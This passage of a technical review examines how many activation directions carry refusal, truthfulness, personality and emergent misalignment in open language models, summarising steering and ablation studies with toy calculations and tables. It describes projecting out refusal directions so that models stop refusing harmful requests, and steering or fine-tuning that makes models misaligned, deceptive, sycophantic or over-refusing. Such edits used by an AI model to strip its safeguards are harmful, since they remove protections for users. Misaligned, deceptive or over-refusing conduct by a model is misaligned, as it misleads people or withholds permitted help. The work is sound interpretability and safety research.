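Projecting out up to ten random directions, as a control, left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged but raised the 1.7B model's share of harmful answers from 22% to 45%. Some of the effect in the 1.7B model may therefore come from general damage to the model. The measurements are also noisy, because the two automated judges agreed only 84% of the time. Winninger's texts were in four languages, which probably spreads the activations over more directions than English alone would.

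### Steering dimensionality

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a definition that requires both adding directions and projecting them out to work. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if using more directions, up to t, never makes either edit less effective, and using more than t brings little or no further gain. An answer counts as a success only if it shows the intended change and remains coherent, so an edit that breaks the model cannot score well.

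They tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the three ways of decomposing contrast vectors described earlier. For addition, they used 50 harmless requests and tuned the layer and strengths on separate data. For projection, they used 50 requests in each of four settings, ranging from plain harmful requests to harmless ones with an instruction to refuse everything.

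For refusals from safety training, one direction was enough. Adding it came close to the highest success rate achieved with any number of directions, and projecting it out stopped most refusals of harmful requests. All three decompositions worked in Qwen, but only singular value decomposition and k-means worked in Llama. The weaker result for principal component analysis is unsurprising because it centres the contrast vectors first.

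For refusals in general, even five directions were not enough. In Llama, the effect of adding k-means directions mostly levelled off at three, but projecting out directions failed in all four settings. In Qwen, projecting out three or five directions made many answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on general refusals.

This doesn't show that general refusal has more than five dimensions. The activations for general refusal came from the last token of a finished answer, while those for safety refusal came from the end of the prompt. The general directions may therefore represent that the text already contains a refusal, rather than the decision to refuse. Another possibility is that a model told to refuse everything does so through a mechanism that no small linear subspace controls.

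The results for safety refusal conflict less with the other studies than they seem to. Winninger also found a large effect from one direction in a Qwen 2.5 model, and Wang and colleagues tested no Qwen 3 models. A behaviour can also have both a five-dimensional concept cone and a steering dimensionality of one, if many directions each work alone but combining them adds little.

### Different directions, nearly the same trade-off

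*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model cannot do, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Most of the directions share the same harmless comparison prompts, which tends to make them more alike, so the underlying differences may be larger.

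Steering along the different directions had very similar effects. Joad and colleagues used a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests, and the unedited model refused half of each. In Gemma, steering along any of the directions raised refusals of both kinds of request to at least 92%. Steering this strong makes the model refuse almost everything, so the directions have little room to differ. Weaker steering is more informative, and it also raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, although some non-safety directions took effect more gradually. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B, which left both refusal rates close to 50%.

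The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. Some produced warnings about harm, and others produced statements that the model is not human or did not understand. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured this in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, using questions that Gemma 2 9B already declined to answer about a model's own instructions. Adding the direction for harmful requests increased words and phrases about harm or refusal from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect, and each condition used only ten prompts.

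Projecting the directions out revealed larger differences. In Gemma, projecting out the direction for a single kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of harmful requests, while projecting out one direction computed from all 11 kinds stopped 81%. For the safety direction, the paper's text describes a collapse in safety-related refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a table showing that projecting this direction out stopped only 2–14% of refusals in the three models.

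### Many readable directions, one control

A toy model can reproduce this pattern with a single control direction. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the activation's first coordinate exceeds 1. Harmless requests have the activation (0, 0, 0), hateful requests have (4, 4, 0) and criminal requests have (4, 0, 4). The differences in means from harmless requests point along (1, 1, 0)/√2 for hateful requests and (1, 0, 1)/√2 for criminal ones. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each direction separates its own kind of request from harmless ones.

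Adding one unit of either direction raises the first coordinate of every activation by 0.71. The two directions therefore produce exactly the same refusals at every strength, and the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. Projection gives a different picture:

| Direction projected out | Hateful request becomes | Criminal request becomes | Refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
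| Hateful, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 4) | Criminal |
| Criminal, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (2, 4, −2) | (0, 0, 0) | Hateful |
| Both combined, (2, 1, 1)/√6 | (0, 2, −2) | (0, −2, 2) | None |
| First coordinate, (1, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | None |

The direction for one kind of refusal can fail to stop another kind even if the model needs only one control direction. Each difference in means may mix the shared control with content specific to the texts used to compute it. Combining texts from different kinds of refusal reduces the share of that specific content.

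Joad and colleagues explain their results similarly. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features active in all 11 kinds of refusal, along with many specific to a topic or style. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two refusal directions with a cosine similarity of 0.25 activated different features but had indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

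Galeone and colleagues built their control direction from the model's output vocabulary rather than from contrasting texts. They subtracted the average vector for words typical of helpful answers from the average vector for words such as "cannot". This explains how the direction could be nearly perpendicular to directions that predicted the behaviour almost perfectly.

Several directions in earlier layers can also influence a single direction in a later one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after extra safety training. They fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and decomposed the change into directions ranked by singular value. In later layers, the leading direction predicted refusal well, and projecting it out at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse.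 Weaker directions at layer 14 responded to features such as fictional framing and raised or lowered the component along the leading direction at layer 25. Projecting out one of these weaker directions affected refusals of only one type of prompt. A direction with a small singular value can therefore have a large effect on refusal for a few prompts, even if a single later direction controls refusal overall.

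Many directions in the same model predicted refusal. At each layer, Pan and colleagues took the most accurate of the 100 leading directions. It was almost as accurate as a trained probe, although its cosine similarity with the probe was near zero. Choosing the best of 100 makes high accuracy more likely by chance. They also report an "effective rank", the number of directions needed to explain a set share of the variance in how training changed the activations. After standard fine-tuning, it was 1 in the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20, but it doesn't measure how many directions an edit needs.

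Mistaken refusals may need different edits from refusals of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied mistaken refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as translating a sentence that mentions violence. At layer 17, the direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Activations for mistaken refusals also needed more principal components to explain 80% of their variance, partly because the tasks were varied and formed clearly separate clusters in the middle layers. Editing the activations gave more direct evidence. Projecting out the direction for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced mistaken refusals by less. Edits designed for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and weakened the refusal of harmful requests less than the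 single global direction did.

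## How many directions carry truthfulness, personality and misalignment

Studies of other behaviours also count directions in two ways that studies of refusal don't. Some count the directions that predict a behaviour, without testing whether editing them changes it. Others count how many directions a whole set of behaviours spans.

### Truth and negation

According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated. The other, the polarity direction, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. A single direction would be the simplest account of truthfulness, but they found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

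Vicidomini reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by writing each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated statements. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.415, so they point in partly opposite directions. An AUC near zero means that a direction almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

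| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, t_A | Affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| Affirmative, t_A | Negated statements | 0.079 |
| General, t_A + t_N | Negated statements | 0.954 |

Vicidomini then took the singular value decomposition of contrast vectors from both kinds of statement together. The leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

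A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose half the contrast vectors equal t_A and half equal t_N, where both have length one and their cosine similarity is ρ. The share of their squared size along t_A − t_N is (1 − ρ)/2, and the share along t_A + t_N is (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = −0.415, these are 71% and 29%. Keeping only the leading singular vector would therefore give the direction t_A − t_N, which reverses its meaning under negation. The difference in means is the average of the two vectors, so it would point along t_A + t_N, the direction that works for both kinds of statement.

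### How much a single truth direction misses

Vicidomini compared the leading direction for affirmative statements with a probe that can use the whole activation. The statements come in pairs that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". CounterFact is a dataset of facts, many of them obscure.

| Statements | Pairs | AUC, one direction | AUC, full probe |
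|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini takes the gap between the two columns as a sign of how many directions carry truth, and proposes that truth spreads over more directions when a model doesn't know the facts. The evidence for this is weak because the gap is nearly the same for common facts (0.051) as for CounterFact (0.062), although the model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly.

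Vicidomini also reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as factual knowledge increases. In the paper's figures for 14 models, the two Llama 3.2 models fit this pattern, but the Gemma and Granite models don't. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B scored slightly lower than the base version on knowledge of the facts (34% against 36%), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). A gap can also be small because there is little for even the full probe to detect. In OLMo-2-1B the gap was 0.028, but the full probe reached only 0.644.

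The result is more convincing for mixed datasets, where one direction has to cover several kinds of fact and the gap grows to 0.203. Vicidomini also fitted separate directions for different categories of fact. The pattern of angles between these directions was similar in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement noise. The number of directions truth appears to need therefore depends on how many kinds of fact the researcher includes.

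The number of directions found can depend on punctuation. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and recorded the activation there, so that the last token was the same in both sentences of a pair. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which would make truth look one-dimensional. Vicidomini's explanation is that the identity of the answer word dominates the contrast vectors when the sentence ends there.

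*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different argument for more than one dimension. In 16 models, probes learned directions for "is true" and "is false" that were not exact opposites, so the two did not lie on a single axis. However, a probe's direction depends on how activations spread within each class as well as on the class means. If the data also include statements that are neither true nor false, the three class means can form a triangle, which takes two directions to describe even if one is enough to tell true from false.

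None of these results shows how many directions one must edit to change a model's behaviour. Vicidomini edited activations, but measured how well a direction could separate true from false statements afterwards, not how the model's answers changed.

### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tested edits by applying the concept cones from research on refusal. They asked five models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then optimised directions to meet three goals:

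- Adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to a false statement.
- Projecting it out makes the model answer "No" to a true statement.
- Answers to unrelated instructions stay almost the same.

For each cone, they drew 64 directions at random and tested them one at a time. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
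|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

A single direction changed at least 98.6% of answers in every model. In the three larger models, nearly any direction in a five-dimensional cone changed the answer. As with refusal, this shows that many directions each work alone, and doesn't imply that an edit needs five of them.

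The figures for Qwen 2.5 3B also show that the search for cones is unreliable. A four-dimensional cone with edges b₁ to b₄ contains the two-dimensional cone with edges (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2. Since the four-dimensional cone worked 78.9% of the time, there is probably a two-dimensional cone that works more often than the one the search found, which worked 45.1% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the correct answer to every true statement was "Yes". A direction that makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would meet the first two goals without representing truth, and the unrelated instructions might not reveal this if few of them call for a yes-or-no answer. Gao and colleagues found a similar confusion, where much of a steering vector's effect came from making an answer's letter more likely. Asking whether each statement is false would separate the two explanations, because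 the correct answer to a true statement would then be "No".

### One trait and a set of traits

A study of personality can count the directions that one trait needs or the directions that a set of traits spans. If each trait contributes only one vector, decomposing those vectors can show how many directions the set spans, but not whether any single trait needs more than one.

Suppose five traits each have one direction of length one, and every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Without centring, the leading singular vector accounts for 60% of the directions' total squared length, and each of the other four singular vectors accounts for 10%. The participation ratio is 2.5, although each trait has one direction. If the five directions were perpendicular, the ratio would be 5. A low participation ratio for a set of traits therefore means that their directions resemble each other.

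An engineer may still need five directions to steer the five traits separately. In this example, each trait's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the leading singular vector, so adding that vector would increase all five traits together. Only the four weaker directions distinguish one trait from another.

The labels can also limit how many directions are found. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 characters from films and other media, which gave every character a score for each of the Big Five traits. With five scores per character, the method can find at most five directions, however varied the characters are. If the villains among them tend to be both disagreeable and emotionally unstable, the choice of characters will also make the scores for those two traits correlate.

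Likewise, we can't infer how many directions fear needs from the number of emotions a study labels. Steering gives better evidence about a single emotion. In the comparison by Xenos and colleagues, adding one difference-in-means vector was enough to make the models express the intended emotion much more strongly.

### Misalignment as a set of behaviours

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have suggested violence when asked unrelated questions. Like personality, misalignment covers several behaviours that may or may not change together.

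In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured the change in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the changes had a participation ratio of 1.63 out of a possible 8. Shuffling the behaviour labels raised the ratio to 7.38. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance and raised all eight behaviours. The second accounted for 9.8% and mostly reflected deception.

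These numbers are based on scores for the models' answers, so they cannot be compared with counts of directions in activations. The strong first component may also reflect the models more than misalignment. Before the calculation, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average for each dataset, which leaves mainly differences between models. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, the average change was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. If some models are easier to misalign in every respect, one component will dominate even if each behaviour has its own mechanism.

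Models with the same overall rate can also differ in individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on a widely used set of eight questions. In the median pair, the largest difference in any one behaviour was 0.28, four times the difference expected from resampling the test items.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

In 2025, Soligo and co-authors computed a difference-in-means direction for misalignment in models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most of these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8, which suggested that separately trained models converge on one direction.

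Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B with more varied datasets. They also rewrote some conversational datasets as code without changing the content.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
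| Qwen | Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row is especially informative because only the format changed. Li and colleagues also tested the directions by projecting them out of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. They conclude that a shared direction may not exist across all settings.

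The results are still compatible with one shared control direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds its directions from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and cautions that these directions may also encode content or style. Suppose the first coordinate controls misalignment in every model and the second reflects the format of the text. The difference in means might then be (1, −1) for medical advice and (1, 1) for insecure code. These two vectors are perpendicular, although they have the same component along the control direction.

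| Edit to the medical model's activation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | (1, −3) |
| Project out its own direction | (−1, −1) |
| Project out the insecure-code direction | (2, −2) |

The first coordinate falls from 1 to −1 after the first edit and rises to 2 after the second, which matches the pattern in Olmo. So a difference in means from one dataset can be the wrong direction to remove from a model trained on another dataset, even if both models use the same mechanism.

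Li and colleagues also fitted a direction in the original model's activations to predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They tested it on small changes to eight questions, such as adding random tokens or rephrasing. Its correlation with the misalignment scores was 0.33 to 0.75 in six tests, compared with −0.06 to 0.69 for the difference in means. This advantage is unsurprising, since they trained the direction to predict such scores. They did not use the direction for an edit.

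### Activation shifts across datasets

Another way to look for a shared mechanism is to compare how training changes activations on different texts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) ran insecure code and toxic answers through Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. For each dataset, it decomposed the differences between the two models' final-layer activations into directions. The second direction for insecure code closely resembled the first direction for toxic answers.

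Giordani takes this as evidence that both kinds of text depend on the same safety mechanism, which fine-tuning on insecure code erodes. If so, keeping only the leading direction for insecure code would miss the mechanism. But the shared direction could instead reflect style and formatting, which instruction tuning also changes. It could also be a coincidence, since comparing three directions with three others gives nine chances to find a match. Repeating the analysis with harmless texts would show whether the shared direction is related to safety. Giordani did not test the direction by editing activations.

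Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied the shifts that narrow fine-tuning itself causes. They recorded how activations changed on the training prompts and took the principal components of those changes. They then used between 1 and 128 components to reconstruct the change x on each unrelated test prompt:

x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ).

Here μ is the average change on the training prompts, and the columns of V are the chosen components. The shifts on training and test prompts were moderately to highly similar, so the fine-tuning affected both in related ways.

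It is hard to infer the number of directions from how closely x̂ matches x, because the reconstruction starts from μ. If every prompt's activations shift by nearly the same vector, x̂ will closely match x however many components it uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how similar each change was to μ alone. Like Giordani, they compared activations but did not test which part of the change causes misaligned answers.

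### Low-rank vectors against the difference in means

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* provides that test for Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on insecure code, computed the average change in its activations, and added this vector to the original model's activations. They also tested vectors that combine the leading principal components of the changes. They scaled each one to the length of the average change, added it at the same four layers with the same strength, and counted coherent harmful answers to 313 harmful requests.

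| Vector added | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.0% |
| 2 components | 3.8% |
| 3 components | 7.0% |
| 5 components | 8.6% |
| 7 components | 9.9% |
| 10 components | 13.4% |
| 15 components | 13.1% |
| Difference in means | 23.3% or 33.6% |

The paper gives both figures for the difference in means, from different experiments that used the same layers and strength. It concludes that the steering vectors are approximately low-rank, because the effect rises quickly at first and levels off at ten components.

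The comparison with the difference in means suggests that misalignment does not need ten directions. The strongest component had no effect, and even ten components did much worse than the single difference-in-means direction. The components come from a centred matrix, which leaves out the shift that all the prompts share, and that shift seems to matter most.

The exact sizes of the differences are less certain, because the researchers didn't tune the strength separately for each vector. When they added the difference in means at layers 0 to 15 instead, the rate was 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 but only 12.8% at 3, where most answers were incoherent. Some of the low-rank vectors might therefore have done better at a different strength.

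As a control, they built a vector the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code. It produced no harmful answers on this test or on a second set of 300 requests, so the training data matter. But they did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may also have been a weaker edit.

### Comparing the counts

The numbers below are comparable only between rows with the same entry in the last column. An asterisk marks a count that is not comparable with any other in the table.

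| Behaviour | Models | Method | Directions | Causal test | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 | Wollschläger and colleagues: concept cones | Up to 5 | Adding and projecting out | Directions that each work alone |
| Truth of simple statements | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 | Yu and colleagues: concept cones | Up to 5 | Projecting out changes "Yes" to "No" | Directions that each work alone |
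| Refusal from safety training | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | Wang, Miehling and colleagues: decomposed contrast vectors | 1 | Adding and projecting out | Directions that are enough for an edit |
| Misalignment | Qwen3.5-27B | *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*: difference in means | 1 | Adding | Directions that are enough for an edit |
| Misalignment | Qwen3.5-27B | *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*: principal components | 10* | Adding | Components combined into one vector |
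| One personality trait | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Xenos and colleagues: contrastive covariance steering | 1 to 32* | Adding | Size of the filter applied to one vector |
| Truth, with and without negation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Vicidomini: differences in means for each kind of statement | 2* | None on answers | Directions that predict truth |
| Eight misaligned behaviours | Eight open models | Domingues and colleagues: participation ratio of behaviour scores | 1.6* | None | Patterns in scores, not in activations |

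## When steering along one direction is enough

A single steering vector can work even when a behaviour's contrast vectors vary over many directions, but only if those vectors share a component that affects the later layers. Steering along one direction sometimes fails because of a poor choice of layer, strength or averaging method, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a behaviour needs more directions.

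### Directional agreement

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual contrast vectors d₁, …, dₙ and their mean δ:

a = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, δ).

It is 1 if all the contrast vectors point the same way. For unrelated random vectors it is about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 250 pairs.

High agreement means that the uncentred contrast matrix is nearly rank one. If we scale every contrast vector to length one and stack them as rows, the total squared size is n, and the part along δ is the sum of the squared cosines. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so δ accounts for at least a² of the total. This lower bound is 81% when a = 0.9 but only 25% when a = 0.5.

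Contrast vectors can form a rank-one matrix without agreeing strongly. For example, three vectors of (1, 0) and one of (−1, 0) have rank one, but their agreement is only 0.5.

Agreement also depends on how the texts are paired. In the earlier four-text example, agreement is 0.89 with the original pairs and 0.37 after the swap, although δ is the same in both cases.

### Which vectors worked in Llama 2

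Braun and colleagues tested whether agreement predicts steering success in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, using 36 multiple-choice datasets that each cover one behaviour. For each dataset, they computed δ from 250 pairs at layer 13. They then added δ at a strength of 1 on 500 new questions and measured how the logit of the answer showing the behaviour changed relative to that of the other answer.

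Steering helped on average, but it moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way on datasets with higher agreement, and on datasets whose two classes were better separated along δ, as measured by the discriminability index d′.

Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), shows how much the contrast vectors cancel. On average, they were about twice as long as δ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the contrast vectors in a dataset have the same length, agreement is the length of δ divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and below 0.25. The shared shift then accounts for about a quarter of the contrast matrix's squared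 size in the most steerable datasets and at most 6% in the least steerable. Steering along one direction can therefore work well even when the contrast matrix is far from rank one.

Some of the remaining variation may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose the answers are the letters A and B, and each letter is correct half the time. Each contrast vector is then δ + t or δ − t, where t is the difference between the two letters. If t is perpendicular to δ and 1.7 times as long, the contrast vectors are twice as long as δ and agreement is 0.5. The leading singular vector points along t, but the average is δ because the t terms cancel.

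Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the length of the added vector, δ. Low agreement makes δ shorter, and for small edits the change in the logits is proportional to that length. The share of answers that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because a small edit's length doesn't determine the sign of its effect.

When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, agreement rose but steering did not become more reliable. With each of the seven prompt formats, 29–43% of answers still moved the wrong way. An instruction that appears in every pair probably adds nearly the same shift to every contrast vector, whether or not that shift controls the behaviour.

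Braun also found that other linear classifiers could separate the two classes even in the least steerable datasets. But Braun measured this on the same activations used to fit the classifiers, so it doesn't show that a better steering direction exists.

### A retest in six newer models

In September 2026, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* repeated the comparison in two models from each of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. It used 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, 7 on safety and 5 on truthfulness) and steered at many layers. Half of each dataset was used to compute δ and the other half to test it. Steerability here means the slope of the logit difference against steering strength.

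The study compared four predictors, including the following three. The signal-to-noise ratio divides ‖δ‖² by the total variance within the two classes. Manifold capacity is the smallest number of random dimensions that keeps the classes linearly separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the contrast vectors vary over, based on the distances between neighbouring vectors.

| Predictor | Correlation with steerability, six models | Pooled, controlling for dataset | Pooled, controlling for layer |
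|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset means subtracting each dataset's average from both the predictor and steerability, which leaves only differences between layers. Controlling for layer leaves only differences between datasets. The first two predictors still predict steerability under both controls, although they rank the layers within a dataset less well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 for each after controlling for dataset.

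Behaviours whose contrast vectors had a higher intrinsic dimension were not reliably harder to steer with one vector. The correlation was negative for persona datasets in all six models and positive for safety and truthfulness datasets. One reason may be that intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between contrast vectors, which stay the same when the same vector is added to all of them. Like a centred spectrum, it therefore doesn't measure the shared shift δ, which the edit uses.

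The length of δ is a confounder here too, since it affects both the signal-to-noise ratio and the slope. On the persona datasets, the ratio predicted steerability better than ‖δ‖² or the variance alone in five of the six models, so length doesn't explain the whole result. All the tests used multiple-choice answers and did not measure whether steering made free-form text less fluent.

To find out what the predictors measure, the researchers generated artificial activations by adding random amounts of other features to a known behaviour direction. Across 6,000 runs, the cosine similarity between δ and the true direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with agreement. Both predictors therefore indicate how well averaging recovers a direction that exists. The simulation always contains one true direction, so it can't show how the predictors vary when a behaviour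 has no such direction.

### The cost of finding the layer and strength

Braun and colleagues used one layer and mostly one strength for every behaviour. Robertson and colleagues argue that a direction often fails such tests because the layer or strength is wrong, not because the direction is bad. They think a useful single direction often exists, and that the main obstacle is the effort of finding the layer and strength at which it works.

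The experiments covered 20 concepts, from hedging to constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept and model, an optimiser searched for the best combination of layer and steering strength. It could choose from all layers and nine strengths, which make about 700 combinations in the Llama model, but each search was limited to 50 trials. The optimiser chose each new combination based on the earlier results, and every search was run three times. In each trial, the steered model answered 100 questions, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The score was the average of the two ratings.

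To shorten the search, they searched only the 15 layers with the highest average cosine similarity between all pairs of contrast vectors, computed from activations at the end of the prompt. This average is roughly the square of directional agreement when there are many contrast vectors of similar length.

| | All layers | Best-aligned 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to reach 95% of the run's best score | 13.7 | 8.2 |

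Restricting the search changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average, but it noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the best layers for the Golden Gate Bridge concept were 24 and 25, which the restricted search excluded. Adding the layers with the highest agreement during the response fixed that case and reduced the number of failures to four.

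At four or five minutes per trial, the saving is only about half an hour per concept, and an engineer can't tell that a search has reached 95% of its best score until the search is over. The number of trials also measures how quickly a search approaches its own best score, which may be poor.

### No good direction, or not found

The final scores are more informative about whether a good direction exists. In 10 of 20 cases in Gemma 3 27B, the best single vector scored higher than the average of five prompts asking for the concept, and in eight others it came within two points of that average. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the search chose each vector's setting by its score on the same questions. It is still good evidence that one direction is enough for most of these concepts in that model.

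The results were weaker elsewhere. The best score for "evil" was 59.9 in Llama 3.3 70B and 55.3 in Gemma 2 2B. Perfectly coherent text with no trace of the concept would score 50, so even a full search barely helped, if at all. Scores this low would be expected if no good direction existed, but the search varied only the layer, the strength and a few ways of averaging, so it could not have found a direction that averaging misses.

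How contrast vectors are averaged can matter a lot. In Gemma 3 27B, a few contrast vectors for the Golden Gate Bridge were about ten times as long as the rest and dominated the mean. Scaling every vector to length one before averaging raised the best score by 6.5 points.

Robertson and colleagues also look for concepts whose direction changes with the question. They use a measure called granularity, which is the average cosine similarity between contrast vectors for the same question divided by the average over all pairs. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and took longer to search. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the choice of prompt pair for 16%, and the interaction between them for the rest.

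They conclude that the effect of the question is "irreducible by any rank-1 vector construction", which is in some tension with their main argument that one direction is usually enough. Their steering results don't establish this limit. The question had a consistently large effect on the directions for humour and sycophancy, yet in Gemma 3 27B a single vector for each scored higher than the average prompt. Averaging over questions can leave a common component that is weaker but still effective.

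They also steered along the direction in which the average contrast varied most between questions, and scores fell by 18.8 points on average. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary steering vector, as expected, because centring removes the shared shift. A better test would steer each question with its own vector. If these vectors worked on new prompts of the same kind and no shared vector did, the behaviour would need more than one direction.

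Adjusting the strength is also unlikely to help when even a weak edit moves an answer the wrong way. For small edits, the strength affects the size of the effect but not its sign, so the problem must be the direction or the layer.

### What training a direction adds

A more direct way to find out whether averaging missed a good direction is to train one at the same layer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, did this for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training texts per concept. Their method, ReFT-r1, learns a vector w of length one:

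1. Compute a detection score for each token, sᵢ = max(0, wᵀhᵢ).
2. Average the k highest scores in the text, and add w multiplied by that average to every activation.
3. Adjust w to minimise

−Σₜ log P(yₜ) + λ Σ sᵢ,

where P(yₜ) is the probability that the edited model gives to the next token of a text containing the concept. The second sum covers the tokens outside the top k, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

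Training therefore rewards w both for producing the concept and for detecting it in only a few tokens. After training, steering adds αw to every activation, as it does with a difference in means. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting.

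| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Leading principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

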